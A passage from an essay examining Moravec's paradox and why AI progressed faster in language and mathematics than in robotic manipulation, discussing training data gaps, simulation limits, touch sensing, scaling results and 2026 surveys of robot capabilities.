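| Early | Software engineering | Models complete many tasks that take a skilled person hours |
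| Early | Novels, music and digital art | AI songs on some smaller charts, no clear top-forty hit |
| Early | Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Little evidence |
| Late | Work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Still almost entirely human |

The predicted order looks right so far, but some of it was already visible when the essay appeared. By December 2024, language models were writing a lot of code and image generators were in wide use. A week before the essay, OpenAI had announced o3, which was much better at mathematics than earlier models.

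Erdil did make one prediction that could clearly have failed. Eloundou and colleagues had found in 2023 that jobs requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil argued in March 2025 that such skills should make a job more exposed in the long run, because evolution never gave people especially good methods for scientific reasoning. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support him. He also criticised forecasters for assuming that future AI will do roughly what present AI does. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do at the time didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

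Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's reasoning into scores for about 19,000 tasks in the US government's job database. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four things: how much people differ in their ability to do it, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better methods than neural networks. Management, engineering and science were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Riggers and power-line installers were among the least exposed workers. The scores correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues and negatively with Frey and Osborne's.

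Schaal wanted an index that didn't depend on what AI could currently do, but the language models that rated the tasks were trained on recent text and may have repeated its predictions about which jobs AI will affect. The instructions also used debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data. One of the three models rated only about 60% of the tasks and gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in the title, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five. The index shows what Erdil's theory implies for the labour market, but it is a weak test of the theory.

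### Which tasks get counted

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox, arguing that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Testing it properly would mean collecting tasks of every kind, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines.

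A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which makes four combinations. People who cite the paradox usually mention only two of them: tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as football, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web. They leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, because programmers solve these every day without publishing anything. They also leave out tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because researchers make no progress on them.

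Considering only the tasks on which people and machines differ can by itself produce Moravec's paradox. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for machines, as are half of the tasks that are hard for people, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. But if we ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

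An earlier forum essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, reached a similar view, that difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are only weakly correlated, not opposites. Erdil's position is closer to this than the slogan suggests. He thinks brains and neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, so what is hard for one should be related to what is hard for the other, but that what evolution selected for obscures the relationship.

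*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides some relevant data, though only for work on computers. It tested five models on long tasks in ordinary software and grouped the tasks by how long a person was expected to need. The models did badly on 76% of the tasks expected to take over two hours, 57% of the middle group, and 44% of those expected to take under half an hour. Tasks that take people longer were therefore also harder for the models, the opposite of what the slogan version of Moravec's paradox implies. But the models did well on only 11% of the short tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the seeing and interacting those tasks require.

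Other tests found sharper reversals. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models the small chores economists use to make volunteers exert effort. The models scored 100% on addition but had trouble with visual search, such as counting the zeros in a table, which people find less demanding than addition. According to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), some jobs that would take a person days are not hard for models, but an interactive text menu can stop them completely.

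None of these is a fair sample either. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* advises test designers to reject any task an average undergraduate could solve within a few days, because it would be too easy for models. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes many of the tasks that are easy for both people and models.

One of Narayanan's examples is weaker. He says that thousands of problems will probably stay hard for AI forever because mathematicians have shown them to be NP-complete, a class that includes finding the shortest route through many cities. But NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases become as a problem grows. Computers have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, which no person could do by hand, so practical versions of the problem are easier for machines than for people.

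### Mathematics in 2026

Narayanan claims that reasoning was never easy for machines. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a simplified world. Such programs worked only when somebody had specified all the rules, as in chess. At the start of 2026, Narayanan considered expert reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research unsolved, and called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. He suggested that the limit might be a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and reliably. A computer can check at once who won a chess game, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments.

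Within months, AI systems were doing research mathematics. In February, a group of mathematicians posed ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI solved more than half within a week, with varying amounts of human help. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system in the second round got six or seven out of ten basically right, but still describes the models as deeply flawed research assistants.

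That judgment soon looked dated. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, so they did not come from huge teams of AI agents.

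Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results, so the model had not mostly been searching for them. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions applied one of his favourite tricks to seemingly unrelated problems. He called these solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls AI superhuman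 at solving open mathematical problems, and recalls that a few years ago people mocked such models because they could not reliably multiply.

Superhuman reasoning is therefore real in mathematics. Narayanan could answer that mathematics is a closed field with an excellent verifier, and Lean is the kind of verifier he had in mind. But unlike a chess player choosing among legal moves, a mathematician looking for a proof may have to invent ideas that nobody has listed in advance. Narayanan's explanation has held up better than his conclusion. Machines do seem to improve fastest where something can check their work, but mathematics offered far more room for such improvement than he expected.

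The results are weaker evidence about the rest of research. People chose nearly all of the problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. Law and medicine still have nothing like Lean. Erdil, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, extends the paradox to common sense and to agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many practical steps. Both had stayed difficult while reasoning improved.

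The Riemann hypothesis also shows that the group of tasks that are hard for both people and machines changes over time. In January 2026 almost anyone would have put it in that group. A task's place in Narayanan's scheme depends on the year, whereas Moravec was mainly trying to predict the order in which machines would master tasks.

### Ten tasks

As a small test of that order, the table lists five skills that are recent in evolutionary terms and five that are much older or depend on older ones. If the paradox is right, machines should have matched people at the recent skills first. The dates are rough, and several could reasonably be a year or two earlier or later.

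| Task | Paradox implies | Machines matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Early | By the 1950s |
| Chess | Early | 1997 |
| Translating ordinary text | Early | About 2016 |
| Writing school essays | Early | 2023 |
| Proving open theorems | Early | 2026 |
| Recognising faces in photographs | Late | About 2014 |
| Transcribing recorded conversation | Late | About 2017 |
| Common sense in written answers | Late | About 2023 |
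| Walking and running | Late | 2026 |
| Handling varied objects | Late | Not yet |

Pairing each recent skill with each old one gives 25 comparisons. Machines mastered the recent skill first in 17 and both at about the same time in two, so the paradox scores 18 out of 25 if a tie counts as half. A random order would score 12.5 on average, and 18 or more about 15% of the time.

Ten of those points come from arithmetic and chess, which are among the examples that inspired the paradox. By 1988, computers had long been better than people at arithmetic, and chess programs were already close to the level of the best players. Without those two tasks, the score falls to 8 out of 15, hardly better than chance.

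Most of the paradox's errors are about perception and understanding. In the remaining comparisons, its predictions score 5.5 out of 6 for walking and handling, but only 2.5 out of 9 for faces, speech and common sense.

Different definitions would change the score. Programs proved textbook theorems in logic in 1956, and counting that as theorem proving would raise the score on all ten tasks from 18 to 21.5. Two-legged robots could walk steadily over ordinary ground by the late 2010s, and using that date would lower it to 16.5. Either way, machines mastered faces and speech before they could write a decent essay.

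Narayanan uses vision in much the same way. It was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks suddenly became good at recognising objects around 2012. He adds that researchers had worked out most of the science behind those networks in the 1980s, but that progress had to wait for graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. This history counts against the slogan, but it fits Moravec's own view that slow computers were holding machine vision back.

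Narayanan warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough in handling objects could come as abruptly as the one in vision. The warning is fair, since a skill's evolutionary age might suggest that machines will master it late, but gives no reason to think that progress will be gradual when it comes.

### Is language a success for the paradox?

Moravec's paradox, as Moravec himself applied it, failed to predict AI's progress in language. He expected fluent, sensible conversation to be hard for machines. In 1991 he grouped common sense with perception and movement, and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no information about people, diseases or bicycles. In 1998 he ranked social interaction among the hardest abilities for machines, next to hand-eye coordination, and expected them to converse as intelligently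 as any person on any subject only once they had mastered the hardest abilities. Language models now explain jokes, give sensible advice and discuss almost anything, while robots still struggle to handle jeans.

Minsky's version is no better at predicting what AI learns first. A single language model can discuss diseases, law cases, building plans and orchestral scores, almost exactly the mixture he thought would be slow to learn. Developers trained one network on all these subjects by having it predict text, whereas Minsky expected each kind of knowledge to need its own representation.

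Erdil counts language as a success for his theory, because it evolved recently compared with seeing and moving. He ranks chess as easiest for machines, language as harder and muscle control as hardest, and machines mastered them in that order. But he wrote this two years after ChatGPT appeared, and his theory is flexible enough to have explained the opposite result. Almost every child learns to speak without lessons, and adults differ much less in basic fluency than in mathematics, so his rule about variation implies that ordinary conversation should have been one of the last things machines learned.

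Face recognition is harder for Erdil's argument to explain, since it is evolutionarily old, useful and something nearly everyone does well. He allows for exceptions where machines can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and access to data may explain most of the order in which AI learned these abilities. Faces, speech and prose differ greatly in evolutionary age, but people had already recorded all three in enormous quantities, while nobody had recorded the movements and forces of a working hand on that scale.

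## Why did learning from data work sooner for language than for robots?

Learning from data probably worked sooner for language mainly because far more text than robot data had already been recorded. A single model learned many tasks at once from web text, while people had to deliberately collect data on handling objects. But the shortage of robot data is hard to separate from the physics of touching things, which is a large part of why that data is so expensive to collect.

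### One supply of text, many tasks

In 2016, a team building a program for a language task usually had to collect examples of that task and label them by hand. For example, people would read thousands of film reviews and mark each one as favourable or hostile, and the resulting program could only tell favourable reviews from hostile ones.

Next-token prediction needs no separate labels, because the next token in the text is the right answer. A trillion tokens of internet text therefore supply about a trillion training examples, which cover almost every subject. A model has to do arithmetic to predict what follows "17 × 3 =", and it has to translate to predict the English version printed below a French sentence.

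Grace and colleagues asked about essays, translation, Python programs and telephone banking separately, and respondents probably thought of them as separate research problems. A forecaster in 2016 could see that programs wrote school essays very badly and that very few people were working on the problem, but neither fact mattered much, because models learned to write essays as a by-product of training on text in general. The same models also wrote code and answered open-ended questions, which helps explain why five of the six tasks that most surprised the experts by 2023 involved language or code. Because these advances shared a cause, the forecasting errors all went in the same direction. If every task had needed its own project, some would have come earlier than forecast and others later, and the errors would have partly cancelled out.

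Many researchers also expected language to come late because they assumed that a machine would need experience of the physical world before it could use words sensibly. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, finds this idea in a 1948 paper by Alan Turing, who thought a machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Language models learned to use words without that experience, which surprised most researchers.

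Forecasters in 2016 also had no published rule for how much a bigger model would improve. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, date the first formal versions of such rules, called scaling laws, to about 2017, and the best-known paper on them to 2020. For the amount of training data, the law has the form

L(D) = (A / D)^α

where L is the model's average prediction error, D is the amount of data, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. For language, α was about 0.076. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. That is a modest return, but it was dependable, so a company could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computation OpenAI used for training grew from 1.9 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 in 2019 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in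 2023, an increase of about 11,000 times.

A scaling law predicts a model's average error, but not the year it will pass a particular exam. The forecasters who greatly underestimated the 2022 score on the MATH benchmark made their predictions after the best-known paper on scaling laws had appeared.

The mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 depended on trial and error as well as text prediction. Developers had models attempt huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, and adjusted the models to repeat whatever had worked. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a wrong proof doesn't break anything. A robot, though, practises in real time, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and its mistakes can damage the objects or the robot.

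### What nobody recorded

A page of text fully records what its writer produced, but a video of a cook doesn't record how hard the cook pressed on the knife or what signals went to the muscles. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot needs data linking what it observes to its physical state and its actions. The paper compares five sources of training data, ranging from those that most closely match a working robot to those that are easiest to collect.

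| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, mostly under human control | Camera images with exact motor positions and commands | Scale, since every hour needs a robot and usually an operator |
| Grippers that people hold and move | Gripper movements in real homes and workplaces | The positions of a robot's joints |
| Video of people | Skilled hands and great variety | Motor commands, and usually forces |
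| Simulation | Cheap trials with exact commands | Accurate contact and friction |
| Text and images from the web | Knowledge of objects and instructions | Any record of how to move |

The first source relies mostly on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records every movement. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares it to puppetry in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). An hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and as Sartor and Thompson note, a robot can't produce more than 24 hours of data a day. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that teleoperated recordings tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks in a few places, so much of the data is redundant.

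The recorded movements are also less skilful than ordinary human work, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough to handle a towel but not a shirt button.

In 2015, one of the largest robot datasets held 700 hours of a single task, grasping. In 2026, the largest dataset with a stated length in Ye and colleagues' table had 3,591 hours covering 197 tasks. The variety of tasks increased greatly, but the hours increased only about fivefold in eleven years. Private collections have grown much faster, though most of that growth is recent.

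Data from different robots is also hard to combine. A sentence reads the same on any computer, but a command to turn the third joint by ten degrees moves each design of arm differently. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Researchers can make such data easier to share by recording where the gripper goes instead of what each joint does. This works less well for hands with many fingers, where control depends on the individual joints.

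### Why simulation helped legs more than hands

Simulation can help with the data shortage, since a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once without breaking any. It has worked well for drones and for robots that walk or do backflips, but Goldberg calls it notoriously unreliable for manipulation. When a gripper holds a glass, the result depends on slight bending of the surfaces and on friction that varies with their microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

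*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists the simplifications that simulators make to reduce computation. Simulators mostly treat objects as rigid, replace their surfaces with simpler shapes and handle friction crudely. They also simplify the motors, so the same command produces a different force in the simulator than in the real robot. A program can learn to exploit these inaccuracies and then fail with a real object.

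The survey forecast for the running race held up much better than those for laundry and LEGO, which fits the contrast between legs and hands. There was no internet-sized archive of robot running either, but engineers could generate training data in simulation.

### Copying movements and copying words

Robots usually learn manipulation by imitating demonstrations, and small errors in imitation cause more trouble with movements than with words. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, about 50,000 for English in Brooks's account, so it can choose exactly the one a human writer used. A robot's movements vary continuously, so its copy of a demonstrated movement is always slightly off. The error leaves the arm a little away from any position in the demonstrations, where the program has fewer relevant examples to draw on, so its next error may be larger.

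Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some control problems, any program whose commands vary smoothly with its situation and involve no complicated randomness makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. Earlier work had shown that errors in choosing from a fixed list grow at most polynomially, for example with the square of the number of steps. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds for a robot that receives 50 commands a second.

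The result holds even in systems that settle on their own after a small disturbance. In one deliberately difficult simulation, random commands eventually led to smaller errors than any trained program did, because they didn't keep pushing the system in the wrong direction.

However, the proof concerns worst cases, and the same work identifies ways around it. A program can commit to several movements at once instead of reconsidering after each one, or generate its movements by a more elaborate random process. Demonstrators can also cover a wider range of situations, so the robot has examples to follow when it drifts. Robot builders were already using the first two methods. The theory therefore helps explain why plain imitation worked less well for robots than for text, but it doesn't set a permanent limit.

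### Ninety thousand years against 57

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. We can convert that to reading time by assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reader who manages 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 90,000 years

One of the largest collections of manipulation data belongs to the start-up Generalist AI, which reported 500,000 hours in April 2026:

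500,000 hours / 8,766 hours per year ≈ 57 years

The ratio is about 1,600 to one, and it understates the gap because the 57 years contain no robot data. Generalist AI collected that data with devices that people wore while they worked, and added only about an hour of robot data for each task it reported. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings from actual robots of nine designs, or a little over two years.

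Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year gap rests on a similar conversion, though he counted images as well as text. In August 2025 he put the largest reported robot dataset at about one year, collected in under a year, and said that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He meant to show the size of the gap, not to forecast a date, and the rate soon rose. Three months later, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, or 31 years, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, reaching 90,000 years would take about 1,500 years. The company said collection was accelerating, but its total reached 500,000 hours by April, which is roughly what a steady 10,000 hours a week would give.

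The comparison shows the difference in scale, but an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects. Measured in bytes, the robot data is larger. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text fill 60 terabytes, while Generalist AI says it has compressed dozens of petabytes of recordings, hundreds of times as much. Most of those bytes are nearly identical video frames of the same table. An hour of text is much denser, because a writer may have spent a week on what takes ten minutes to read.

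No one knows how much data a robot needs. The 90,000 years is the reading time for a mature language model's training data, but GPT-3 was good enough to sell with about 1,800 years' worth. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, which would take about 60 years to read. By this crude measure, the largest manipulation datasets of early 2026 were about as large as GPT-2's.

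Many robot models start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a mug is. But *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that this broad knowledge doesn't make a robot's movements more precise, because precision depends on the manipulation data.

### Does more data make robots better?

More data has helped robots so far. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested models on tasks in unfamiliar conditions and found that success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000, with no sign of levelling off. The test didn't hold computation constant, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

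Video of people has been more useful than Goldberg expected. He noted that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video but thought software would not be able to extract precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Several groups have since had success with video filmed from the worker's own viewpoint, which is much easier to use than most YouTube video. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots kept improving as the amount of such video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), human video helped only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours, so earlier, smaller experiments could easily have missed the benefit.

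The largest test so far used a million hours of video, which Dyna Robotics describes as about 170 years of waking experience. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. All of these models also received some training on robots afterwards. Each tenfold increase in video added about 11 points on average. If that rate continued, a perfect score would take about 20 billion hours, so video alone looks like an inefficient route to reliability. Progress on single tasks can be much more sudden, though. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

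Sartor and Thompson reached a more optimistic conclusion from 327 papers, finding that performance improves faster with scale on robot tasks than on language tasks. The comparison is loose because they measured how often robots succeeded, while scaling laws for language describe prediction error. Only 13% of the papers tested the effect of scale, and some of the curves were fitted to just three data points. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points that rise and then flatten.

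### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates compound over a long job, as with the robot emptying a dishwasher. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for 20 steps, first without retries and then with the robot allowed to retry any failed step once.

| Success at each step | Whole job, no second tries | Whole job, one second try per step |
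|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

The same formula applies to a language model writing a long program, so multiplication alone can't explain why robots are behind. The last column suggests that the difference lies in how easily each can retry a failed step. A programming agent can run a test, see that it failed, undo the change and try again. A robot has to notice the failure first, and some failures can't be undone. Suppose each step works 95% of the time. If every failed step can be tried once more, the chance of finishing 20 steps is 95%. If a fifth of the failures are final, because a glass broke or a screw rolled out of reach, the chance falls to 79%.

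Robots could learn to recover from more of their mistakes if they had more recordings of failure and recovery to learn from, but Ye and colleagues list these among the kinds of data that are still scarce. People demonstrating a task usually try to do it well, so their demonstrations contain few examples of what to do after dropping something. Text from the web contains more examples of mistakes being corrected, such as the many forum threads in which someone posts broken code and someone else fixes it.

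### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks the companies training humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had already developed ways to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, cameras preserved what the eye needs, and writing preserved words. There is no such tradition for touch, so a system that learns only from video never receives the information a human hand relies on.

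Human hands gather a lot of information through touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch sensors of one broad type in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

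The experiment supports Brooks, though perhaps less strongly than he suggests. The woman eventually lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with a full sense of touch, which a robot trained on video never has.

Experiments on robots in 2026 confirm that touch helps, though the size of the benefit varies considerably. The largest effect is in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), where a robot succeeded 70% of the time on tasks that depend on contact. Success fell to 42% when the model no longer learned to predict what it would feel next, and to 26% when it also received no touch signals. These rates come from only ten attempts per task. In *FTP-1* (2026), a model trained with touch beat one trained on the same movements without it by 9.7 percentage points, or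 15.5 when the comparison left out two lifting tasks.

*Spark-0* (2026) recorded 1,000 hours of touch from human hands. Training on this data raised success on real contact tasks from 44% to 52%, and on tasks the robot did by sight alone from 52.5% to 71.7%, so touch data may improve what a model learns from images. People can evidently record touch, but 1,000 hours is only about six weeks of continuous recording.

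Brooks therefore seems right that touch matters and that most projects have neglected it, but these experiments don't show that it is the main thing robots lack. The robots still failed often with touch sensing, and researchers who study touch tend to choose tasks where it is likely to help. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for customers and investors who are considering humanoids.

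### Engineering, prediction or scale

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he wants companies to start now by building useful robots that combine machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. By this he means explicit methods from geometry and physics that engineers can test one part at a time. These robots would earn money and collect data as they work, and the data would help them take on related tasks.

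His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that he co-founded. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data, at a time when the largest dataset he knew of for general-purpose robots held about one year's worth. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour. Rivière and Denain's survey partly supports his approach, because the jobs that robots did commercially were mostly simple ones that purpose-built systems already did well. But data from sorting parcels may not help a robot much with other tasks, such as handling shirts. Generalist AI found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the amount, and a sorting machine's data comes from the same conveyor belt every day.

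Roboticists disagree about whether to rely on more data or more engineering. A companion paper by researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, described in The Robot Report, summarises the arguments for each. The chief executives of Tesla and the chip company Nvidia are among those who expect the data-heavy approach to produce capable humanoid robots within a few years.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, doubts that the approach behind language models will work for the physical world. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun argues that a machine should predict an abstract summary of what will happen, such as a cup tipping over, and ignore details like the exact pattern of the splash. Some recent robot models learn by predicting both what will happen next and what to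 do. But many of them predict detailed video, so their progress doesn't settle whether LeCun is right.

Generalist AI takes the opposite view, declaring that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". It found that prediction error fell with more data according to a power law, as it does for language, and that more data also raised success rates on real robots. Its smallest models, with a billion adjustable numbers, stopped improving as the data grew, while models six or seven times larger kept improving. Xiaomi's researchers, who tested on only 20,000 hours of data, found that extra data helped more than a larger model and called data the primary bottleneck. The two results are compatible because a small model runs out of capacity only when there is a lot to learn. But Generalist AI's slogan is hard to reconcile with the fact that it keeps collecting 10,000 hours of data a week.

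Robots might also benefit from the strongest general AI models, a route that none of these camps emphasises. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observes that robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data and use fairly small language models to interpret instructions. Using the strongest general models might let them skip some of that work. Anthropic reports that chat models with no robotics training can sometimes put a plate on a stove, though they can't control a humanoid without a separately trained movement program.

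### Data, physics, hardware or money?

Lower investment is the simplest explanation for why robots fell behind, and Epoch AI's figures seem to support it at first. In August 2025, the largest manipulation models used about 1% of the training computation of the leading AI models. That figure overstates the computation devoted to robotics, because it includes the training of any language or vision model inside the robot's software. The largest training run specifically for robotics used about 10²³ operations, while xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, about 5,000 times as many.

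Epoch AI instead suspects that the gap exists because laboratories lacked enough data, or good enough robot hardware, to make larger training runs worthwhile. Many of the best manipulation systems came from laboratories that were also building much larger models, so those laboratories had the computers and chose not to use them for robots. Epoch AI bases this inference partly on conversations with roboticists, and the figures omit some important models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, for lack of information. Driverless cars also support this view, since they came late even though companies spent billions on them.

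However, money did affect how much data there was. The largest known datasets grew from about one year of data to more than 50 within months of Goldberg's editorial, once companies began paying thousands of people to record their work. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, recording 90,000 years would cost about $16 billion, a small part of what the big technology companies spend on data centres in a year. Earlier investment could have narrowed the gap. Language developers never had to decide whether to pay people to produce data on that scale, because others had already written the text for other reasons.

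Teleoperation is a rough way to test whether a robot's hardware is holding it back. If a person can fold a shirt by controlling a robot's arms, the arms are good enough, and the robot's control program is what keeps it from folding the shirt alone. People routinely fold laundry this way to record training data, so weak hardware can't be the main reason the laundry forecast failed, except perhaps for speed. Hardware matters more for finer work. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use, and most robots still have the two-fingered gripper that engineers developed in the 1960s, which can't do everything a hand does no matter how much video the robot is trained on.

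The shortage of data and the difficulty of physics are harder to separate as explanations for slow progress in robotics. Robots that run also had little recorded experience to learn from and could fall and break, yet they improved quickly once simulators became good enough. If simulators handled friction and soft materials equally well, engineers could generate years of practice for robot hands overnight, and the shortage of recordings would matter much less. The physics of contact therefore held robots back in large part by making training data hard to produce. Forecasters in 2016 could have known that robot data was scarce and contact was hard to simulate, but they had much less reason to expect that a machine could learn to write, translate and program from ordinary web pages.

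## What can robots do at the end of 2026?

Robots can now do a few simple handling jobs correctly about 99% of the time, after roughly an hour of training data for each job. They have begun to do housework in homes they have never entered, where the best published model succeeded in 56% of its attempts. General-purpose language models now beat specialised robot programs on some tests of robot control, although they are slow and expensive.

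### Fourteen tasks in February

In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded how well robots could do 14 tasks. They chose economically important tasks with enough evidence to judge, and assessed the best robot for each, whatever its shape.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking and placing goods of varying weight and fragility; navigating underwater |
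| Pilot deployment | Real use in few places or for narrow purposes | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
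| Early research | Only fragments work | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot, but picking and placing goods in warehouses was the only one of the eleven handling tasks to do so. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area closed to people, and calls for help with the rare item it can't manage. From interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain concluded that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Parcel sorting was a grade or two behind. One of Figure's humanoids had sorted parcels for an hour on uncut video with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it took about four times as long as a worker would.

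The main bottleneck was transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks missing from the training data. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing exactly what it had practised. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, for example, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that one lock. Warehouse owners can work around poor transfer by arranging the building to suit the robot, but households can't, because people buy new pans and move the furniture.

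Rivière and Denain thought speed mattered less. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, which makes up for part of the difference. In a 20-hour day, a robot that takes three times as long per item produces what a person does in under seven hours, and one that takes ten times as long produces what a person does in two.

### What a robot can fold

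The 2016 laundry forecast failed, but how badly depends on the items in the laundry. The table gives the results Rivière and Denain collected.

| Item | Company | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% over 24 hours | About 60% of human speed |
| Towels for commercial clients | DYNA Robotics | 99% passed for quality | Not given |
| T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | About 5 times slower than a person on simple items |
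| Jeans and other harder items | Physical Intelligence | 75% | At least 10 times slower for jeans |
| Inside-out T-shirt | Physical Intelligence | Not given | About 20 times slower |

The survey's standard for folding basic laundry allowed a robot up to ten times as long as a person and didn't require it to undo any buttons. The robot still took about twice the time allowed on an inside-out T-shirt.

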